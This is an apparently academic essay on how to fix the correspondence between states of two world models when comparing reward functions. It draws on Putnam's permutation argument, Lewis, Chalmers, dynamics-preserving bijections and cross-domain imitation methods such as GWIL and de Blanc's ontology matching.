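Hilary Putnam used a free mapping to argue about language. An interpretation $I$ assigns an object $I(c)$ to each name $c$, and a set of objects $I(F)$ to each predicate $F$, such as "is a cat". Let $\pi$ be a permutation, a one-to-one rearrangement of all the objects in the world, and define a new interpretation by

$$I_\pi(c) = \pi(I(c)), \qquad I_\pi(F) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(F)\}$$

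Under the new interpretation, "$c$ is $F$" is true exactly when $\pi(I(c))$ belongs to the rearranged set. That happens exactly when $I(c)$ belongs to the original set, so the sentence keeps its truth value. The same holds for relations, and for "all" and "some", because $\pi$ uses every object exactly once.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, gives the example of an interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" refers to cats, with every other word adjusted to compensate. "Cats purr" is still true, because "purr" now applies to the dogs that have taken the place of purring cats. In the version that PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* summarises, "cat" might refer to cherries. Putnam developed the permutation argument further in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. As premises and a conclusion, it is:

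1. If anything fixes what our words refer to, it is the requirement that certain sentences be true, namely our best theory and our reports of observations.
2. Whenever one interpretation makes those sentences true, a permutation gives another that makes exactly the same sentences true but assigns different things to the words.
3. So nothing fixes what our words refer to.

Putnam didn't accept this conclusion, but used it against metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passes every possible test might be false. He held that the way we use a language, including how we verify its sentences, already settles its interpretation.

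The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives a related argument based on theorems of logic. Suppose an ideal theory is consistent and correctly implies that the world is infinite. The completeness theorem implies that some abstract model makes the theory true, and the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that some such model is exactly as large as the world. We can then match the model's elements one-to-one with the things in the world and let each word refer to the things matched with what it refers to in the model. This makes the theory true of the world.

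Putnam added observations to a construction of this kind by replacing the elements that stand for observable things with those things themselves. Every observation report is then correct, but the words for unobservable things can still refer to almost anything. If we require matched states to look the same, we can expect the choice of correspondence to remain similarly free wherever several states look alike.

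Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument doesn't need the theorems, since any large enough collection can supply a copy of any given model. Lewis credits Newman with the essential idea.

### Is a constraint "just more theory"?

An obvious reply to Putnam is that causes connect words to things. On the causal theories that Saul Kripke and Putnam himself had proposed, people single out an individual and name it, and later speakers intend to use the name for whatever earlier speakers meant by it. On this view, "cat" refers to cats because of the word's history, even if some permutation would make the same sentences true.

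Putnam answered that adding a causal theory of reference to our total theory is "just adding more theory". The new sentences contain the word "causes", which a permutation can reinterpret along with all the other words. Every unintended interpretation then makes the causal theory true in its own sense of "causes". He gave a similar answer to anyone who appeals to what we *would* observe in other circumstances, because "would" also needs an interpretation.

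Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint with a statement of it. Let C be the constraint that words refer to the things at the start of the right causal chains. An interpretation must *conform* to C, so that "cat" actually refers to the things at the start of those chains. Making the sentence that expresses C true is not enough, because an interpretation on which "cat" means cherries and "causes" means something equally strange can do that and still violate C.

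The ring example shows why this distinction matters for rewards. Suppose a critic rejects the swap of positions 1 and 3, which made A and B identical, because a correspondence must respect clockwise steps. The analyst could keep the swap by redefining "one step clockwise" on the second ring so that it leads from 0 to 3, then to 2, 1, 4, 5 and back to 0. The swap would then respect clockwise steps in the new sense. But running the second ring's clockwise action still takes an agent from 0 to 1, so the swap satisfies the wording of the critic's requirement but not the requirement itself.

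Lewis conceded that this may not win the argument against Putnam. Whatever constraint a realist describes, a sceptic can ask how the words in the description got their reference, and can ask again after every answer. Lewis thought the realist's account might still be true, even if the rules of debate allow this.

An analyst comparing rewards doesn't have to settle this. Lewis distinguishes between adding a few new terms to a language we already understand and trying to fix the reference of every word at once. Putnam's argument is about the second. A detective who says "Jack the Ripper is whoever committed these murders" is doing the first, because the detective's other words already have meanings. The analyst is also doing the first. The analyst and the critic already share a language for describing both models, and they can run the models' actions and look at their sensor readings, so only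 the state correspondence remains to be fixed.

Global scepticism about reference would also give no particular reason to distrust comparisons between models, because anyone who accepted it would have to doubt which states reward A is about even if reward B didn't exist.

Causal theories of reference also suggest how to get an anchor, a pair of states known to match without relying on reward or the models' internal structure. Suppose an engineer puts a robot on its charging pad and notes which state each of two models outputs. The engineer then knows that these two states match, just as people at a naming ceremony know which baby has received the name. Putnam objected that pointing needs interpretation as much as words do. That is a serious objection to an explanation of how reference is possible at all, but it isn't a practical reason to doubt which pad the robot is on.

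### Lewis on naturalness

Lewis relied less on causes than on a proposal he adapted from G. H. Merrill. On this proposal, some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. The class of silver things is a better candidate than the class of green things, and both are far better than an arbitrary collection. Most interpretations that a permutation produces assign arbitrary collections to our words, so this constraint counts heavily against them.

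Lewis treated naturalness as a matter of degree, measured roughly by how long a definition must be when stated in terms of the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils need long definitions, and an arbitrary class would need a far longer one. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances making our theory true with assigning natural referents, which may leave some words slightly indeterminate.

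Preferring simple correspondences to complicated ones applies the same idea to states. A rule that matches states by position and heading has a short definition, while one chosen to make rewards agree may need a separate clause for every state. But the same rule can have a short definition in one vocabulary and a long one in another. Lewis answered this problem by taking the basic vocabulary from physics, but an analyst with two abstract state sets may have no comparable source.

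van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism", because it holds that classes are real and that nature itself divides them into natural and arbitrary ones. Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky". A preference for simple correspondences doesn't have to rest on such a strong view of nature. It could be justified by its record, if simple correspondences had turned out to be right more often in cases where someone could check.

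### Does a rock run every program?

The third argument is about computation. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof:

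1. An object implements an automaton if some mapping from the object's physical states to the automaton's states makes their transitions correspond.
2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because signals from its changing surroundings always affect it.
3. Any grouping of total physical states counts as a physical state.
4. So every ordinary object implements every automaton without input.

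Putnam mapped the physical states of a rock to the states of an automaton that alternates between A and B. He divided the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven intervals, and let $s_1$ to $s_7$ be the sets of physical states that the rock passes through in each. He mapped $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ and $s_7$ to A, and $s_2$, $s_4$ and $s_6$ to B. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. If running the right program were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds, so Putnam concluded that computation can't be the foundation for a theory of mind.

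Putnam had matched only a *trace*, the record of one run. Chalmers replied that implementation requires more. *Whenever* the object is in a state mapped to A, it must move to a state mapped to B, however it got into the first state. The rock fails this test in two ways. A small change in its surroundings at 12:03 could have sent it to a physical state outside the mapping. And if the automaton also has states C and D that this run never reaches, the mapping assigns no physical states to them.

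This is an early form of the dynamics constraint, and the difference between a trace and a whole machine matters for goals too. An agent that starts in the state worth 3 and stays there receives 3 at every step under both A and B. Any correspondence that matches the state worth 3 in A to the one in B reproduces that record, however it maps the other five states. To compare the goals, we also need to know which behaviour is best under each reward when the agent starts from the other states.

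Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers with a weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program for a finite period. If only what actually happens can affect a mind, matching a trace might be enough to raise Putnam's problem again. Even if this view of minds is right, it doesn't help to compare rewards, because different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

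Chalmers also found a weakness in his own reply. Suppose an object contains a *clock*, a part that reliably passes through a series of states, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position someone sets it to. We can map the clock's successive states with the dial at 1 to one run of the automaton, and its states with the dial at 2 to a run that starts from a state the first run never reached. We can continue with further dial positions until every state of the automaton has appeared. All the required conditionals then hold, including those about runs that never happen. So almost any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, even under the stricter definition.

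The trick depends on having many spare physical states and being free to group them in any way. A bijection between two six-state rings has neither. An MDP also constrains the mapping more than an automaton without input does, because the next state depends on the action and the mapping has to hold for every action. But a many-to-one function from a very large model has some of the same freedom as the mapping from the rock, so requiring it to preserve the dynamics may rule out fewer mappings than it seems to.

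Chalmers chose not to exclude the arbitrary groupings directly, because he doubted that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could rule them out. Lewis thought there was such a distinction, at least as a matter of degree. Their replies therefore lead to different constraints on a correspondence, and an analyst can accept either without the other.

### The debate about implementation today

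Chalmers's considered answer was to use automata whose states have several components. A physical system then has to have separate parts that correspond to the components, with the same causal relations between them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the causal requirement more precise, mainly for artificial neural networks. Let $L$ be the detailed system and $H$ the algorithm it may implement. An intervention $i$ changes some part of $L$, for example by holding a value fixed. A map $\tau$ translates the states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ translates the interventions. The requirement is that

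$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. Intervening on the system, running it and translating the outcome must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Even this leaves a lot of freedom, because the analyst may first recode the system's variables. Suppose one circuit receives two pairs of inputs. It checks whether the first pair match, checks whether the second pair match, and then checks whether these two results are the same. A second circuit also checks the first pair, but it calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs and has no component that checks the second pair. The analyst can still work out whether the second pair match by comparing the result of the first check with the final answer, so after recoding, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm. However,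 some of the matching interventions on the second circuit are complicated, because they change what a component calculates instead of holding its value fixed.

Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted recodings, which has the same role as the admissible set of correspondences. They report a recent theorem that, under mild conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the recodings are unrestricted. Even with causal and counterfactual requirements, then, avoiding triviality still depends on which recodings are allowed.

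They accept the permissive definition but deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. A useful mapping should help predict what the system will do with inputs that weren't used to find the mapping. For example, a child who uses the first circuit's algorithm to solve the two-pair task with shapes and faces, and who can tell up from down, should also solve it with shapes and arrows. In one trained network, rotating the space of internal activations was enough to reveal this algorithm. They suggest that modest recodings like this are more likely to generalise because the recodings stay close to how the network works. They expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of system.

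A freely chosen function between state sets would be useless for this kind of prediction. It matches each state separately, so a perfect fit on the states whose rewards the analyst has seen gives no information about the rewards of the others.

### What carries over to rewards

In all these cases, a claim that *some* mapping works is much weaker than it sounds:

| Subject | Given in advance | Chosen to fit | What success shows |
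|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world | The things and the required structure | The relation | The number of things is right |
| Reference of words | The sentences to be made true | What each word refers to | The theory is consistent and the world is large enough |
| A rock's computation | The rock's history and the automaton | The grouping of physical states | The rock never repeats a total state |
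| Agreement of rewards | Both rewards | The matching of states | The values are compatible under the type of matching allowed |

But Putnam's permutation differs from the swap on the ring. It changes the reference of every word together, so no sentence changes its truth value. The swap moves the rewards and leaves the actions where they were. "The state worth 3 is one step from the state worth 1" is true of the first ring under A and false of the second ring under B, and the swap doesn't change that. So a critic can detect this bad correspondence from the two models alone, by comparing their dynamics.

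The real counterpart of Putnam's permutation is a correspondence that preserves everything the two models contain. Suppose two models describe the same corridor, with a reward at the left end in one and at the right end in the other. Flipping the corridor end to end preserves every move and makes the rewards agree, even though the agents are rewarded for going in opposite directions. If the models contain only dynamics and rewards, the analyst cannot detect the mistake from them. As in Newman's argument, the analyst knows the structure but not what it is the structure of. Unlike Russell, the analyst can walk to one end of the corridor and check which state each model assigns to it.

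## Do the dynamics fix the correspondence?

Requiring a correspondence to respect the dynamics rules out the swap of positions 1 and 3 on the ring but not the flipped corridor. The protection this gives depends on how symmetric the models are, and we can calculate it exactly.

### Moving and then translating

Take two models with dynamics $T_1$ and $T_2$ and the same list of actions, and a bijection $\varphi$ from the states of the first to those of the second. From a state $s$ and an action $a$, there are two routes to a state of the second model. We can take the action in the first model and translate the resulting state with $\varphi$, or we can translate $s$ and then take the action in the second model. The bijection preserves the dynamics if both routes give the same probabilities for every state and action:

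$$T_2(\varphi(s') \mid \varphi(s), a) = T_1(s' \mid s, a)$$

This version matches actions by name, so "clockwise" on one ring has to be "clockwise" on the other. Sometimes the names carry no information, for instance because two engineers numbered the motors of two robots separately. The analyst may then also choose a bijection $\psi$ between the actions, and the requirement becomes

$$T_2(\varphi(s') \mid \varphi(s), \psi(a)) = T_1(s' \mid s, a)$$

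Neither equation contains a reward, though definitions in the literature often do. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), which studies agents that must cooperate without shared labels, requires a matching to preserve rewards as well as dynamics. In one of its examples, two players each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players without shared labels can't settle on one of the nine, but both can find the tenth because its reward is different. Using the reward this way is sensible for players who know they share it. An analyst who is testing whether two rewards agree can't use it to tell the levers apart, and without it all ten are interchangeable.

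### Any two matches differ by a symmetry

An automorphism relabels a model's states (and, if allowed, its actions) without changing the dynamics. If $f$ is a dynamics-preserving bijection from the first model to the second, then every such bijection is $f$ followed by an automorphism of the second model, and different automorphisms give different bijections.

The proof needs two facts. If $f$ preserves the dynamics, so does its inverse, because the equation can be read in either direction. And if two maps preserve the dynamics, so does one followed by the other. Now let $g$ be any other dynamics-preserving bijection, and define

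$$h = g \circ f^{-1}$$

The map $h = g \circ f^{-1}$ goes from the second model back to the first and then forward to the second again. Both steps preserve the dynamics, so $h$ is an automorphism of the second model. It is the only one that satisfies $h \circ f = g$, because $f$ is invertible. Conversely, following $f$ with any automorphism of the second model gives another dynamics-preserving bijection. If the actions are also rematched, the same argument works with $f$, $g$ and $h$ standing for pairs of maps.

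*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves this for its stricter kind of matching. The proof uses only inverses and composition, so it still holds without the condition on rewards.

If the two models match, there are as many matches as either model has automorphisms. If a model has no symmetry, there is one match, and the analyst can compute it before looking at either reward, as a fair comparison requires. If the model has symmetries, more data about the dynamics won't help the analyst choose among the matches, because they all predict the same transitions.

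The same limit appears when the states are continuous and hidden. In *Properties from Mechanisms*, Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) found that a learner that knows the exact rule by which hidden quantities evolve can recover them only up to transformations that commute with that rule. If the rule adds 1 to a position at every step, positions measured from a different zero also obey it. Interventions can reduce this ambiguity. *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems* (2024) cites a result that if someone can perturb each hidden variable, only the order and scale of the variables remain unknown.

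### The ring and some other models

On the ring with actions matched by name, $\varphi$ must send the clockwise neighbour of each state to the clockwise neighbour of its match. Where position 0 goes therefore determines where every other position goes, so only the 6 rotations are possible. If we also allow clockwise to be matched with anticlockwise and vice versa, the 6 reflections are possible too. "Stay" can only match itself, since no other action leaves the state unchanged. The dynamics therefore allow 12 of the 720 bijections.

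Every rotation or reflection carries B's two valuable states to opposite sides of the first ring. Six placements are possible, and two of the 12 maps produce each one:

| Carried B puts its 3 and its 1 at | Maps | Correlation with A | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 2 | 0.864 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 4, or 3 and 0 | 4 | 0.045 | 0.69 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | −0.227 | 0.78 |
| 2 and 5, or 5 and 2 | 4 | −0.364 | 0.83 |

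None of the 12 dynamics-preserving maps is among the 24 bijections that made A and B identical. A dynamics-preserving map keeps the number of steps between any two states the same, but the valuable states are one step apart in A and three steps apart in B. If the right correspondence preserves the dynamics, A and B are different goals, whichever of the 12 maps is right. The analyst reached this conclusion without choosing among the maps, so it isn't circular.

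A successful match is much weaker evidence. Suppose positions 0, 1 and 2 of a ring are safe and the other three are not. Rotating the ring by three positions preserves the dynamics and matches every safe state with an unsafe one, so "be in a safe state" and "be in an unsafe state" agree perfectly under this map. The constraint also does not help separate A from its negation. The best free bijection gave those two a correlation of 4/11, and half of the 12 dynamics-preserving maps give the same correlation.

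Other models leave very different numbers of bijections:

| Model | Actions matched by name | Actions rematched |
|---|---|---|
| Six-state ring | 6 | 12 |
| Same ring, but moves from position 0 fail 10% of the time | 1 | 2 |
| Walled 10 × 10 grid with four directions of movement | 1 | 8 |
| Six states, with one action that leads to each | 1 | 720 |
| Six states, where every action leads to a uniformly random state | 720 | 720 |

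In the last model, every transition has probability 1/6, so relabelling the states changes nothing and the dynamics don't constrain the match at all. The 24 bijections that make A and B identical are available again. (In that model no policy does better than any other under either reward, so there is also no behaviour by which to tell the two goals apart.)

The model with one action per destination is more worrying because an agent's choices matter a great deal in it. If the action names are trustworthy, "go to state 4" identifies state 4 and the state correspondence is unique. If they aren't, any relabelling of the states works as long as we relabel the actions in the same way. The action names can therefore determine nearly all of the correspondence, so they need to be justified. An analyst who picked them to make the rewards agree would again be choosing the correspondence freely.

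An extra action can never add matches when action names are fixed, since it only adds equations to satisfy. It can add matches if actions may be rematched. For example, a six-state ring whose only move is clockwise has 6 automorphisms, and adding an anticlockwise move raises this to 12 if the two moves may be swapped.

If every map that preserves the dynamics gives the same comparison between the rewards, the analyst doesn't need to know which map is right. On the ring with unreliable moves at position 0, two maps preserve the dynamics: the identity and the reflection that exchanges 1 with 5 and 2 with 4. The reflection leaves B unchanged, so B's correlation with A is 0.864 under both maps.

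Finding the symmetries of a large model can be hard. According to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, finding them for its class of models is equivalent in difficulty to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels.

### Behaviour carries over, but its meaning may not

So far, a small EPIC distance between A and the carried reward $B \circ \varphi$ has bounded regret only for agents in A's model. If $\varphi$ preserves the dynamics, the bound also applies to an agent that optimises B in B's own model. Every policy in one model then has a counterpart in the other that takes the matching action in each matching state. The two policies produce matching paths with the same probabilities, so they earn the same expected return under B and its carried version. The counterpart of an optimal policy is therefore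 also optimal.

But the counterpart may behave quite differently in the world. In the flipped corridor, one agent walks left exactly as efficiently as the other walks right.

### Recovering the match from behaviour

The theorem establishes when a unique match exists but gives no method for finding one from limited data. Zweig and Bruna (2020), in *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, studied a learner that must imitate an expert in a relabelled copy of a known environment. They give the example of a video game on a brighter monitor, where every screen looks different but the game is the same. The learner knows the original model and the expert's policy. It sees the states the expert visits in the copy, but not the expert's actions, and must find the bijection between the two sets of states.

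Let $M$ be the matrix of probabilities that the expert goes from each state to each other state. The learner sees a reordered version of $M$. Zweig and Bruna first rescale the matrix to

$$L = D^{1/2} M D^{-1/2}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the long-run share of time spent in each state. They then factor it as $L = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, the singular value decomposition, in which $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and each column of $V$ is a direction associated with one of them. They call the matrix *friendly* if all the singular values differ and no column of $V$ sums to zero.

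A friendly chain has only the trivial symmetry. A relabelling that leaves the chain unchanged must send each column of $V$ to itself or to its negative, because no other direction shares its singular value. Relabelling reorders a column's entries without changing their sum, so a column with a nonzero sum can't become its own negative, and every column stays the same. No two states have the same entries in every column, so the relabelling must leave every state in place.

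The argument also shows how to find the match. Each state's row in $V$ identifies it, so the learner pairs the states whose rows are equal. This recovers the bijection exactly, in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. A random walk on the six-state ring fails both parts of the condition, because its singular values repeat (1, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0) and every column of $V$ except the first sums to zero. Friendliness is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so an unfriendly chain might still have only one match.

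With a finite record of the expert's behaviour, the learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities. The number of observations needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, but it also grows as the chain gets closer to being unfriendly. Zweig and Bruna handle rare states by ignoring those the expert visits less than a fraction $t$ of the time. The resulting imitation error is at most

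$$\frac{2t|S|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If the expert visits every state more often than that, the recovery is exact (with high probability).

This result is encouraging for imitation, but an analyst comparing rewards shouldn't use the method unchanged, because the matrix $M$ combines the dynamics with the expert's policy, which depends on the expert's reward. On the ring, for example, patient agents with a discount factor above 0.58 take the shortest route to position 0 and stay there, under both A and B. From position 3, the agent with reward A goes through 2, while the agent with reward B is indifferent between the two routes. If it also goes through 2, the two agents behave identically everywhere. Their behaviour has no symmetry, so aligning it gives a unique match, the original numbering, with a correlation of 0.864, the highest the dynamics allow. The ring's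 dynamics alone leave 12 candidates, and aligning behaviour selects one that pairs the two states the agents value most, so the match again depends on the rewards. Zweig and Bruna can assume that both experts follow the same policy, but that is close to what the analyst is trying to find out. The analyst should instead use the transition probabilities for each action separately, or data from a policy chosen without regard to reward.

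Zweig and Bruna also considered a learner that has no expert to watch in the copy and must explore on its own. They built a small environment whose two halves are mirror images, except that a state in one half leads to a particular ending with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and its twin does so with probability $1/2 - \varepsilon$. Any method that imitates well with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs a number of transitions of order

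$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

in at least one of the two possible labellings. Telling 51% from 49% thus takes about a hundred times as much data as telling 60% from 40%. A slight asymmetry makes the match unique in principle and can still leave it unknown in practice.

### Matching distances instead of transitions

If the two models differ in their number of states, or in the number of dimensions that describe a state, no bijection of the kind above need exist. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, proposed Gromov-Wasserstein imitation learning (GWIL) for such cases. It compares distances within each model, so it never needs a distance between a state of one and a state of the other. Write $x$ and $x'$ for pairs of a state and an action visited by the expert, $y$ and $y'$ for those visited by the learner, and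 $d_E$ and $d_A$ for distances within their two spaces. The method looks for the coupling $u$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x,x',y,y'} \big|d_E(x,x') - d_A(y,y')\big|^2 \, u_{x,y}\, u_{x',y'}$$

The coupling must respect weights given by the shares of (discounted) time the expert and the learner spend on each pair. The learner then trains on a reward that increases as this sum gets closer to zero.

A freely chosen coupling could make almost any two rewards look alike by splitting states, matching one state with two different ones. Here, splitting a state adds to the total mismatch in distances, because the distance from that state to itself is 0 but the distance between the two states it is matched with is not. A coupling with zero total mismatch therefore splits no states and must be an isometry, a matching that keeps all distances. If we measure distance on the ring in steps and weight all states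 equally, the couplings with zero mismatch are exactly the 12 bijections we already had.

Theorem 1 of Fickinger and colleagues assumes that isometries of states and actions carry the expert's model onto the learner's and preserve the transitions, the starting distribution and the reward. A policy that minimises the distance to an optimal expert is then isometric to an optimal policy in the learner's own model. Because the theorem assumes that the rewards already correspond, it can't be used to test whether they do. Also, a policy that is isometric to an optimal policy need not be optimal, as the paper notes.

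As an extreme case, suppose the expert on the ring starts in the state worth 3 and stays there forever, so it visits only one state-action pair. A learner that stays forever in any other state also visits only one pair. Any two single points are isometric, so the cost is zero. By this measure, the learner can imitate the expert perfectly while staying in a state worth 0.

A milder version of the problem appeared in the experiments. In one, a two-legged walker learned from a demonstration by a simulated cheetah trained to run. Depending on the random seed, the walker learned to move forward, which was optimal, or backward, which was not. The demonstration was the same in both cases, and the distances did not favour either direction. In another experiment, with a maze and its mirror image, GWIL found an optimal policy. The authors had expected this because every policy isometric to an optimal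 one is itself optimal in that maze.

GWIL also hardly counts as a test of dynamics. The experiments used straight-line distances between the numbers that describe states and actions, and the method ignores the order in which the agent visits them. Two squares of a maze can be close in a straight line but many steps apart because of a wall, as Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) point out for gridworlds in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. A distance measured in steps would be closer to the requirement we started with.

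More recently, Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat the ambiguity as a practical problem in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, noting that models may match in several ways, perhaps infinitely many. They ran GWIL on six simulated robot tasks and report that it barely learned anything. On a hopping task it scored 9.8, against about 2,290 for their own method, which uses a few expert demonstrations from the learner's domain. They suspect that the isometry problem caused this. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate this cause from two others. They had changed GWIL to learn from a fixed dataset, and they gave it only one expert trajectory from the other domain, while their own method had 400 expert trajectories and 2,000 weaker ones from that domain.

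Their results also show why good performance is weak evidence for a map. When they removed everything transferred from the other domain, the score on the hopping task rose to about 2,534, and a four-legged robot improved too. On those tasks the learner did well without needing the map to be right. (Their method also fits the map partly to a learned reward signal, so the map wouldn't be independent of reward in any case.)

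The idea of matching by internal relations is not confined to robots. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) aligns data from two modalities without any paired examples, by seeking the match that best preserves similarities within each. Its objective is to maximise

$$\operatorname{Tr}(K_X T K_Y T^{\top})$$

where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ hold the similarities and $T$ is the match. If some reordering $P$ of the second dataset leaves $K_Y$ unchanged, then $T$ and $TP$ score exactly the same, so the old limit applies here as well. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, presents a few known pairs as an alternative route where they are available.

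### When no exact match exists

Real models are rarely exact copies of each other, and Zweig and Bruna themselves call the assumption too strict in general. Two robots with the same job may have different motors. The right correspondence between them then won't preserve the dynamics exactly, so an analyst who requires an exact match couldn't compare them.

The obvious response is to allow some error. For each state and action, compare the two routes from before and find the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of states. Call the worst case over all states and actions $\varepsilon$. If $w$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, a policy and its counterpart have expected returns that differ by at most

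$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,w}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At each step, the chance that the two models send the agent to different places is at most $\varepsilon$. When they do, the later rewards differ by at most $w/(1-\gamma)$. Summing this over discounted time gives the bound. On the ring, $w$ is 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns differ by at most 2.7, when the best possible return is 30. For a more patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, the same error gives a limit of 297 out of 300, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

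Allowing error also allows matches that exactness rules out. If two bijections each have an error of at most $\varepsilon$, then composing the inverse of one with the other gives a symmetry of the second model with an error of at most $2\varepsilon$. Approximate matches are therefore unique only up to approximate symmetries, and there may be many more of these than exact ones. On the ring whose moves fail 10% of the time at position 0, only two maps are exact, but a tolerance of 0.1 allows all 12 again.

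A large enough tolerance readmits the circular matches. Of the 24 bijections that make A and B identical, the least disruptive get the transition wrong for 6 of the ring's 18 state-action pairs, and the swap of positions 1 and 3 gets 8 wrong. An analyst who accepts a match that gets two-thirds of the transitions right can again make the rewards agree perfectly, so the tolerance has to be fixed before anyone sees which maps produce that agreement.

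We can sometimes show that no good map exists without searching through every map. *TERRA* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the map, a Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy between two models is at most twice the mismatch of any admissible map. If the discrepancy is large, every admissible map must also have a large mismatch. The discrepancy in *TERRA* includes differences in reward, and using those would be circular here, but the same argument works with the transition term alone.

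Many-to-one maps help when one model has more states than the other. They usually require the total probability of moving into a group of merged states to equal the probability of moving to the state that represents the group. Soni and Singh (2006), in *Using Homomorphisms to Transfer Options across Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains*, start from a definition that also requires equal rewards, then drop the reward condition, which gives them more maps to try when transferring skills. In their block-stacking experiments, a learner given skills for laying three or four blocks flat on a table learned to reverse a stack of seven blocks more slowly than one starting from scratch. Skills for reversing smaller stacks helped. The dynamics of the two worlds approximately matched in both cases, so a dynamics match by itself was weak evidence of whether the tasks were alike.

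The symmetry theorem doesn't cover many-to-one maps. Suppose no action changes the state, and we map four states onto two. One map can merge three of them, and another can merge them in pairs. Both preserve the dynamics, and no relabelling turns one into the other. Merging can also destroy the dynamics we want to preserve. In the house with a finely divided kitchen, a step towards the hall may take the agent out of the kitchen from one spot but not from another. Once we merge the spots, the chance of leaving depends on how the agent got there. Vereecken and colleagues describe a similar case and show that it allows many merged models, depending on how we weight the original states.

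Methods that learn a map by making transitions agree can also fall into a degenerate solution. *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (2020) warns that if its dynamics model and the map were trained together, they could send everything to zero and satisfy the objective perfectly. The method avoids this by training the dynamics model first and then freezing it. On the ring, the equivalent degenerate solution maps every state to a single state and every action to "stay". Soni and Singh's definition excludes it by requiring the map to use every state and every available action of the smaller model. *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (2026) notes that existing methods for learning such maps assume the two domains are similar enough and have no performance guarantee.

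In De Blanc's two corridors, with four squares and five, an approximate match can leave the goal undecided. The actions are "left" and "right", and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. If the actions keep their names, no function from the five squares to the four preserves every move, but two functions each fail on only one of the ten combinations of square and action. One merges the two rightmost squares and the other merges the two leftmost. If the old goal was to stand at the right end, the first function rewards the last two squares of the new corridor and the second rewards only the last. These carried rewards have a correlation of 0.61 and an EPIC distance of 0.44, so they are further apart than A and B were under the original numbering of the ring. If left and right may trade names, two more functions tie with these, and both put the reward at the wrong end. De Blanc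 measured the error differently, and his search split the middle square instead. We can't choose between the tied functions by counting broken moves, though a sensor that detects a wall on the right would identify the last square immediately.

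## Do shared observations fix the correspondence?

The dynamics alone don't determine whether the goal in de Blanc's longer corridor covers the last square or the last two. But his agent also senses whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and his method matches states on these sensor readings as well as on their transitions.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model receives a *motor symbol* (the agent's action), moves to a new state and outputs a *sensor symbol*. The agent's body determines which symbols exist, so the old and new models share both sets of symbols and differ only in their states.

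For each action $x$, the old model has a matrix $T_0^x$ whose columns list the probabilities of the next state from each current state. A further matrix, $A_0$, lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The new model has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$. The method looks for two stochastic maps at once. One, $\varphi$, sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the other, $\theta$, sends each old state to a distribution over new ones. (De Blanc writes $\theta$ as $\varphi^{-1}$, though it need not be a true inverse.)

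We can use the old model to predict an action's effect in the new one by translating the current state with $\varphi$, applying $T_0^x$ and translating the result back with $\theta$. So $\theta T_0^x \varphi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and likewise $\varphi T_1^x \theta$ should be close to $T_0^x$. Both models use the same symbols for readings, so readings don't need translating back, and $A_0\varphi$ should be close to $A_1$ and $A_1\theta$ to $A_0$.

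De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the approximation, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is 0 when the two are equal and infinite when $q$ rules out something that can happen. Adding up the divergences of all the columns, the method minimises

$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\theta T_0^x\varphi) + D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\theta)\Big] + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\theta)$$

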